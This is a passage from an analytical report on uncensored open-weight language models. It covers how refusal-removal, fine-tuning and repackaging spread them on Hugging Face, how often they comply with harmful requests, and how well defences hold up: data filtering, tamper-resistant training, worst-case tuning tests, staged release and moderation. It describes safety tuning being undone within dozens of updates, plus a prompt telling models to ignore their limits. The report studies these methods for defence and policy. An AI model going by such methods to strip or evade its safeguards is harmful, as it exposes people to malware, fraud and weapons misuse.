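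Lin and colleagues count a model as uncensored even if it never had safety tuning to remove. The most downloaded model on their list is the original Mistral 7B, a base model, with 20 million downloads. The list also includes Zephyr and R1 1776, from which Perplexity set out to remove only political censorship. Ten models account for nearly half of the downloads, and seven of those came straight from the organisations that trained them. These downloads are poor evidence of demand for uncensored models, since developers fine-tune Mistral 7B for all sorts of purposes.

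Without the compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' count falls to 2,951. At 10a Labs's monthly rate, there would be about 1,960 originals by October 2025. The two figures are compatible because Lin and colleagues also include blends, base models and models from before 2024. NPR's figure probably includes compressed copies, since each has its own listing on the hub. By July 2025, Lin and colleagues had found only 548 models made directly with the technique, and they put the copies in a separate category.

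Sokhansanj's search terms match some models whose refusals nobody tried to remove. For example, a model trained to play fictional characters may carry the label "roleplay" and still refuse dangerous requests.

All these totals are small compared with the whole hub. The 12,182 uncensored models, copies and blends that 10a Labs found by March 2026 equal about half a percent of the 2.43 million public models on Hugging Face that January. The share among language models must be higher, because the hub also holds image generators and many other kinds of model. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the 8,608 repositories, though about a tenth of them had no download data. At the time, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct alone had 38.4 million downloads.

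### How often they comply

Labels show only what a producer intended, so Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones. Each model received 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. Nearly all the requests made no attempt to trick the model. The altered models complied with 80.0 percent on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent, counting partial answers as compliance. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its judgement of whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7 percent of a sample of 300.

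A 14-billion-parameter model could be as compliant as one with 70 billion, so people with modest hardware didn't have to settle for a less compliant model. Only 2.6 percent of the altered models' answers made no sense. The gap in average compliance between the altered and unaltered models would have been wider without one unaltered model, a small version of R1, which complied with 39 percent of the requests. The other four unaltered models complied with 18 percent or fewer.

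Sokhansanj chose the best representative of each model family, favouring large and recent models over the most downloaded ones. The 80 percent figure therefore describes these 20 models and may not hold for a typical downloaded model. Sokhansanj also did not compare each altered model with the original it was made from. Lin and colleagues did, sending each model 55 harmful prompts and recording how often it answered without using any of 227 stock refusal phrases.

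| How people made the uncensored model | Parent models answered | Resulting models answered |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Removing refusals without retraining | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Blending models | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compressing a model | 71.9% | 68.1% |

A model can avoid every refusal phrase and still give a useless answer, so two other language models also scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Fine-tuned models and those altered without retraining averaged between 4.3 and 4.5, while the original models they were made from averaged between 1.5 and 1.7.

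Removing refusals without retraining was thus no more effective than fine-tuning, and possibly a little less, though with only 12 models for each method, the difference may be due to chance. These results make it more likely that people turned to the technique in late 2025 because it had become easier than because it worked better.

Blending and compression did little to change how often models refused, since most of the parent models were already uncensored. A compressed copy of an uncensored model answers about as many harmful requests as the original, so someone who only compresses models can distribute one whose refusals someone else removed.

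### Repackagers as carriers

Many people cannot run an altered model as its producer publishes it. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB at the usual precision and require a good gaming graphics card. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about a quarter of the space and runs on an ordinary laptop.

People other than the original producers do most of the compressing. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts that repackage uncensored models, while only 24 percent of producers repackage any. Originals have an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but repackagers heavily favour some producers. They have made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original, compared with just under two per original for everyone else.

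Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. The largest, with 2,905 copies, runs a partly automated system and takes requests from the public, who have started about 3,000 discussions there. The third largest seems to have no special interest in uncensored models, since they make up 364 of the more than 26,000 it has converted. Another 218 copies came from a community of about 4,000 people who convert models of all kinds for Apple computers.

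These accounts act more like suppliers than like the adopters diffusion research usually describes, who persuade one another. They offer the models users request and whatever others become available. Hugging Face says that such intermediaries now steer much of what typical users can run. They also distribute ordinary models.

It is unclear whether repackagers copy uncensored models more often than others. *Hf derivatives monthly*, a data set on the hub, lists about 9,600 compressed versions of Qwen models and 123,000 fine-tunes and adapters. By that count, compressed copies would be far rarer among Qwen's derivatives than among uncensored models. But many of the adapters may be small experiments that nobody wanted to run. The data set also sorts derivatives by the maker of the parent model, so a compressed copy of somebody else's Qwen fine-tune may not appear under Qwen.

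Copying also makes an altered model hard to withdraw. If the producer deletes the original, the copies remain in other accounts. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to at least one of five other platforms. 10a Labs concludes that changes at a few large repackagers would affect more of the supply than comparable action against producers.

Downloads are even more concentrated than copies. Sokhansanj's article gives the top five accounts 60.6 percent of downloads, the top ten 76.8 percent and the top 20 85.8 percent. Its abstract attributes over 60 percent to the top 5 percent of providers, but this must be a slip for the top five, because 5 percent of the 1,303 accounts would be 65, and the top 65 cannot have a smaller share than the top 20. 10a Labs repeats the slip and also wrongly applies the figure to the number of models.

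Sokhansanj's figure for downloads of compressed models probably understates the importance of repackagers. Compressed models are 47.5 percent of the repositories but have only 10.1 percent of the downloads, while the largest repackager alone has 21.5 percent, or 9.2 million. The 10.1 percent is probably much too low because Sokhansanj treated a model as uncompressed whenever its labels did not mention compression.

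### Why applications rose before the tool

Growth in applications built on uncensored models sped up in mid-2025, several months before the tool came out in November. This suggests that a shortage of such models had not been holding developers back. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. Developers created about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

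10a Labs attributes it to Ollama, a free program that downloads a model from an online library and runs it on the user's own computer, also with a single command. The instructions for 43 percent of the projects mention Ollama, while those for 14 percent mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. A single family of uncensored models, by Eric Hartford, powers 30 percent of the projects, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its place in Ollama's library. Models from the producer whose 192 originals drew so many copies power only 109 projects, but these are the most popular, with 4,264 of the 11,600 stars GitHub users have given to all the projects.

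This explanation makes sense because an application usually needs only one model. When the tool appeared, developers could already choose from nearly 2,000 originals and several times as many copies, so another few hundred a month made little difference. Running a model on an ordinary computer had been the harder part, and Ollama and the repackagers had largely solved this. Making a removal technique easier therefore increased the number of altered models much more clearly than the number of things people built with them.

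However, the evidence is based on timing, and 10a Labs gives no figures for how Ollama's use grew. It also does not compare these projects with other AI applications, which may have multiplied just as fast because coding assistants made every kind of program easier to write in 2025. The data stop about four months after the tool's release, too soon to rule out a delayed effect.

A separate survey confirms that many people were running open models this way. Over 293 days of scanning, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,108 computers running Ollama that were open to the internet. The most common models were ordinary Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, and 72 percent of the formats were 4-bit compressed.

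SentinelLABS found a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its limits on at least 201 of these computers, about one in 900. The researchers could see only some of the computers' instructions, so the true number is higher. These instructions were prompts, which don't change a model's weights, and computers left exposed by mistake may not be typical. But the survey gives no sign that most people who run open models at home are looking for uncensored ones.

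### What people use them for

Nobody can routinely observe what a person does with a model on their own computer, so the evidence on misuse comes from published code, paid services and criminals' own accounts.

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 projects, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous. Chatbots made up 37 percent of the projects, while cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16 percent each. Nine projects were dedicated malware generators.

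Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious projects. Two security professionals spent a week reviewing GitHub projects by hand and identified 229 that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of them (6 percent) malicious and most of the others benign. All 14 offered role-play or storytelling that the researchers labelled "not safe for work", a category that includes sexual material but also, for example, a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The sample was smaller and about eight months older, but definitions probably explain much of the gap. One reviewer might classify a program that probes a network for weaknesses as a hacking tool, while another might consider it ordinary equipment for a security tester. The 25 percent figure also comes from an AI classifier that nobody checked. Publishing a project does not mean that anyone uses it, and the projects average about seven stars each.

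The evidence of use on commercial websites is firmer. Lin and colleagues identified 52 sites that ran uncensored models, and classed 43 as offering malicious services. Most of these offered the same broad kind of role-play, often sexual, which is legal in many places when it involves only adults. One site had over 14,000 active users and had reportedly hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse, which it had started to remove. The researchers also found 32 listings about uncensored models among 16,106 on three underground forums. Some advertised services for writing malware, and others taught newcomers how to build their own.

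NPR reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also reported that a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get round a model's refusals in order to make scam calls, and that another user recommended the tool. These are unverified statements by people who may have been boasting. An AI security executive told NPR that such models have legitimate uses, such as catching criminals and helping with cybersecurity research, and a researcher said the police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

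The most serious recent warning came in November 2026, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to AI services. The agency added that the software gave attackers no new abilities, and that ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

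Neither the agency's quoted statements nor Martin's article mentions altered models. Attackers may not need them, because the hacking software was originally written for people who test their clients' defences, and an unaltered model may well help with work that looks like a legitimate test. Attackers who buy illegally resold access to a closed model also get it with its refusals in place. The warning is good evidence that cheap open models help attackers, but it doesn't show how much removing refusals contributes.

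## 2024 to 2026: attempts to make safety tuning last

Since a single command can remove most of a model's refusals, some researchers have looked for protections that survive later changes to the weights. A maker can choose the pretraining data, train the model afterwards to resist further tuning, or decide at release who gets the weights and when. Once the weights are public, the sites that host derivative models have more control over those models than the original maker does.

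### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous biology by filtering text on subjects related to biological weapons out of the training data. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word pieces). They then tested the models on fairly harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

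The filter has two steps. A program first searches every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then separates the worrying documents in the remainder from ordinary biology. Because the classifier processed so little of the text, it used only about 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model.

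For most of the training, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4 percent of them. This must have removed much harmless biology, but the team found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The filtered models did no better than chance on the stand-in questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either.

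Even 10,000 updates is not a high barrier. The attempt took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 updates can probably run thousands. They expect getting the data to be harder. The research data set they used and its test questions cost their creators over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

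A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, so a search tool could make up for some of what a model never learned. One of the defences added after pretraining blocked this use of supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood supplied text and further tuning together.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI reused an older filter for hazardous text and roughly halved several biology data sets. They found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved in this way.

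This is weak evidence against filtering. If 100 documents contain a fact, halving leaves about 50, which is probably enough for a model to learn it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering can work, but that the results may be sensitive to how developers do it. They add that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes comparison difficult. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so their favourable view of filtering is not independent support for it.

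### Why filtering suits knowledge better than refusals

Other researchers have filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of the training data, with worse results. After safety tuning, their models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such family of models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist later tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

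They suspect that the difference lies in what the model has to learn. A precise laboratory fact appears in few documents, and a model trained without them can't easily infer it. Complying with a request to write something harmful doesn't depend on any particular fact. A model trained without any threatening letters can still write one to a landlord, because its training data includes ordinary letters to landlords, angry writing, and thousands of harmless examples of carrying out requests. Filtering out all of that material would leave the model useless.

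Filtering therefore does not make refusals last. If someone removes the refusals from a filtered model, it complies with requests for help with a biological weapon but lacks the information to be useful. Filtering is valuable protection when people lack the knowledge to cause harm, but it does very little about threats, scams or hate speech, which any fluent model can write.

Deciding what to filter out is harder for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*'s second update, similarly note that coding ability is both commercially valuable and useful to attackers. Most of the documented misuse of open models so far involves cyberattacks or sexual content, so filtering out dangerous biology would have prevented little of it. The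 case for filtering depends on preventing rarer events that could do far more damage.

### Tamper-resistant training

A developer that has pretrained a model can try to make it resist later changes. In one group of methods, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less.

Another method, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject. The developer trains LoRA adapters on harmless text and on text about that subject. The training penalises any change from the model's original activity on the harmless text. On the forbidden subject, it penalises any overlap with the original activity, so the model can no longer process that subject as it used to.

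These defences have done much worse in outside tests than in their inventors' own. Inventors often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues, reviewing outside tests, report that the best defence lasted several hundred updates and that attackers could consistently undo leading methods within dozens of updates. Defences that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method, TAR, out of their comparison partly because earlier tests had found that it did both.

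Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", training meant to erase dangerous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which ten unrelated examples were enough. The numbers are all small, and they vary because the researchers attacked different defences in different ways.

The defender has to choose in advance which kinds of tampering to train against, so anyone who downloads the weights can try another kind. The knowledge also usually remains in the model, as it does after ordinary safety tuning, so more training can make it usable again.

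Even a much stronger defence might not stop uncensored models from spreading. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users, who don't modify weights, to organisations with resources comparable to those of a model's maker. They point out that ordinary users don't need to defeat a defence themselves, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. Making safety tuning 100 times as expensive to remove would discourage most hobbyists from trying, but they could still download a model that one capable team had modified.

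Tamper resistance might still help prevent accidents, such as when the tutor's developer unknowingly weakens its refusals, but current methods don't reliably prevent these either. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the team trained the protected model on Wikipedia articles.

### Only makers control pretraining

Circuit breaking requires training only adapters, so a small developer could apply it. But this would protect only that developer's own derivative, since anyone who wanted an unprotected model could start from the maker's original weights.

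Filtering has to happen before the model learns from the data, which puts it out of reach of almost everyone who tunes open models. Filtering takes little compute compared with pretraining, but it is still a large job for a small team. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 15 times what supervised fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took. Somebody then has to pretrain the model. EleutherAI's involvement shows that a non-profit can help do this, but the resulting models were not competitive with others of their size.

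DPO, adapters and one-command removal all made it easier to change a finished model, but none of them lets a small developer control what the model learned during pretraining. Each has therefore increased the number of people who can change a model's behaviour, but not the number who can apply the most durable protection. Small developers who want a safe derivative can still add safety examples or use Han and Takahashi's training-free repair, though others can remove either protection with the same kinds of tools.

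That leaves much of the responsibility with makers. Casper and colleagues write that private companies currently have limited reasons to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. Filtering is a preventive innovation in Rogers's sense, and a maker that filters carefully also risks removing some useful knowledge from its model.

### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that the model's safety tuning would not last and tested how dangerous the model could become without it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could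 do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software to reduce refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering the model's scores on general tests. They then trained the model further to improve its skills in biology and hacking.

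The resulting model scored below OpenAI's o3 overall on the company's tests, and OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. On biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the tuned model did not reach High, and the company released gpt-oss.

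The comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the danger, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same harmful training. But when each new model is compared with those already available, every release raises the baseline for the next, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one. OpenAI also set the threshold and judged the result itself. Because nobody can recall the weights, attackers can later apply methods that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

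Few others could afford such a test at that scale, and it can affect the decision to release a model only if it takes place beforehand. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose maker reported such a test before release. Such testing gives a maker a reason to withhold weights that would be too dangerous without safety tuning, but it does not make the tuning last.

### Staged release

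Staged release is a middle option between keeping a model closed and publishing everything at once. The developer first lets selected testers use the model or offers access through its own servers, and publishes the weights later. In the meantime, it can look for unexpected uses, improve the safeguards or call off the release.

The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

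The framework sorts models into three zones. Makers can publish the weights of a green-zone model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk remains acceptable after other people have removed its refusals or deliberately made it harmful.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) had earlier proposed in *Beyond the Binary* that makers open their models in tiers, according to how much safety they can demonstrate. They also identified the main difficulty with voluntary schemes, which is that if one company decides a model is too dangerous to publish, another can publish a comparable one after hardly any testing.

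The staged release of GLM-5.3 may have given defenders time to prepare, but it didn't keep the model's safeguards in place afterwards. According to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Anthropic found in September that the model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts and, once its safety limits had been removed, complied with every harmful request in the test. By early October, somebody had uploaded a version to Hugging Face and advertised it for offensive cyber operations.

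Makers could in principle keep some control permanently by holding part of the model on their own servers, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions and that sending data back and forth slows the model down. Encrypted models that run only with the maker's cooperation are further from practical use because current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters.

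### What makers disclose

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports and model cards of ten popular language models released in 2025, one from each of the ten most downloaded organisations that published such models that year. They also checked six image and video generators, chosen because people commonly use them to make deepfakes.

| Safeguard | Language models that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
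|---|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 | 0 |
| Tests of deliberate tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and derivatives | 0 | 0 |

Only gpt-oss has tampering tests. The documents for six language models mention safety-related data choices. Those for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 give the subject no more than three sentences, and only those for IBM's Granite 3.3 give it a whole section. Some of these passages are about the data for later safety tuning, which is much easier to undo than filtering before pretraining. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, among others, mention none of the five safeguards.

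Casper and colleagues point out that a maker may use a safeguard without writing about it. They also left out ordinary safety tuning and separate filters because these are not specific to open weights. Still, it is easy to understand why none of the makers reported tamper-resistant training. The methods are costly and tend to fail when outsiders test them, so a company has little reason to adopt one and even less to advertise it. The makers' silence on tampering tests is harder to excuse, since a maker can learn something useful from such tests even if no defence works.

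### Moderation on Hugging Face

Once derivatives start to circulate, Hugging Face can still decide which ones to host. According to 何, its content policy forbids models intended to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 the company removed the version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, questions how well the site follows its own policy. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. He adds that other unrestricted models from the same uploader stayed online after the October removal, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

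The removal suggests that moderators give more weight to a model's advertised purpose than to what it can do. A rule based on purpose is relatively easy to apply and spares models made for research or fiction. But an uploader can get round it by changing the description, which leaves the weights just as useful to an attacker.

Judging models by their behaviour would take far more work than scanning them for malware. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face for malware and found five infected ones. A scanner can find malware in a file without running the model, but somebody has to run the model and grade its answers to find out whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues say that hosting sites already struggle to identify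 models that break their rules.

Tracing a derivative to its parent could help moderators find unlabelled copies of a model they have already removed. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping the whole site would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Watermarks in the weights can also disappear when people compress, merge or fine-tune a model.

The malware case also shows that copies can outlast a removal. Hugging Face disabled all five models, but people had already downloaded them 2,428 times, and one copy was still available through Ollama when Faisal's article came out.

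Future moderation of Hugging Face may depend on a new owner. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), who runs Nvidia, announced on 3 September that his company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026) confirms the agreement. Stokel-Walker already calls it a purchase, but the announcement describes a deal that had been agreed, not completed. Huang promises that the site will remain open to models from every developer. According to Xinhua, he also said that Nvidia could help improve the site's safety and its evaluation of models. Nvidia has the money to pay for better moderation, but it also profits when more people use open models, because many of them run the models on its chips.

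### Whether to act on the large repackagers

A few accounts make most of the compressed copies of uncensored models, so Hugging Face could affect much of the supply by acting on only those accounts. It could ask their owners to stop converting certain models, or remove the accounts if they refused. Tse and colleagues consider hosting platforms one of the main points of control once weights are public, and suggest that platforms could check who their users are and monitor how they use the models.

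Measures against the repackagers would most affect people who can't compress a model themselves. A teenager or an impulsive scammer might give up if they could no longer easily download a compressed model, though a professional criminal group would hardly be affected. The measures could therefore reduce casual misuse even if they did nothing about capable attackers.

However, the large repackagers also convert thousands of ordinary models, so closing an account would take those away from people who have done nothing wrong. The software for compressing models is free, so other accounts could take over the work. Many applications get their uncensored models from Ollama's library anyway. If uploaders learned that words like "uncensored" led to removal, they would probably stop using them, and researchers would lose the labels they rely on to count these models.

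There is also disagreement about whether the models should be online at all. The developer of a tool that removes refusals told Transformer that most demand comes from legitimate research, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate weaknesses in software but sees clear risks in giving them away. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits do not justify the risks. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi favours a compromise in which people could customise a model without removing nearly all its limits. (何 summarises all four views.)

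Hugging Face could require its largest repackagers to refuse models advertised for attacks and to pass on the original model's labels and restrictions, while leaving the rest of their work alone. This seems easier to defend than closing accounts. It would have little effect on legitimate users and make the most openly malicious models harder to find. It would not affect most uncensored models, whose uploaders advertise no criminal purpose, and anyone who already had a copy could keep using it.
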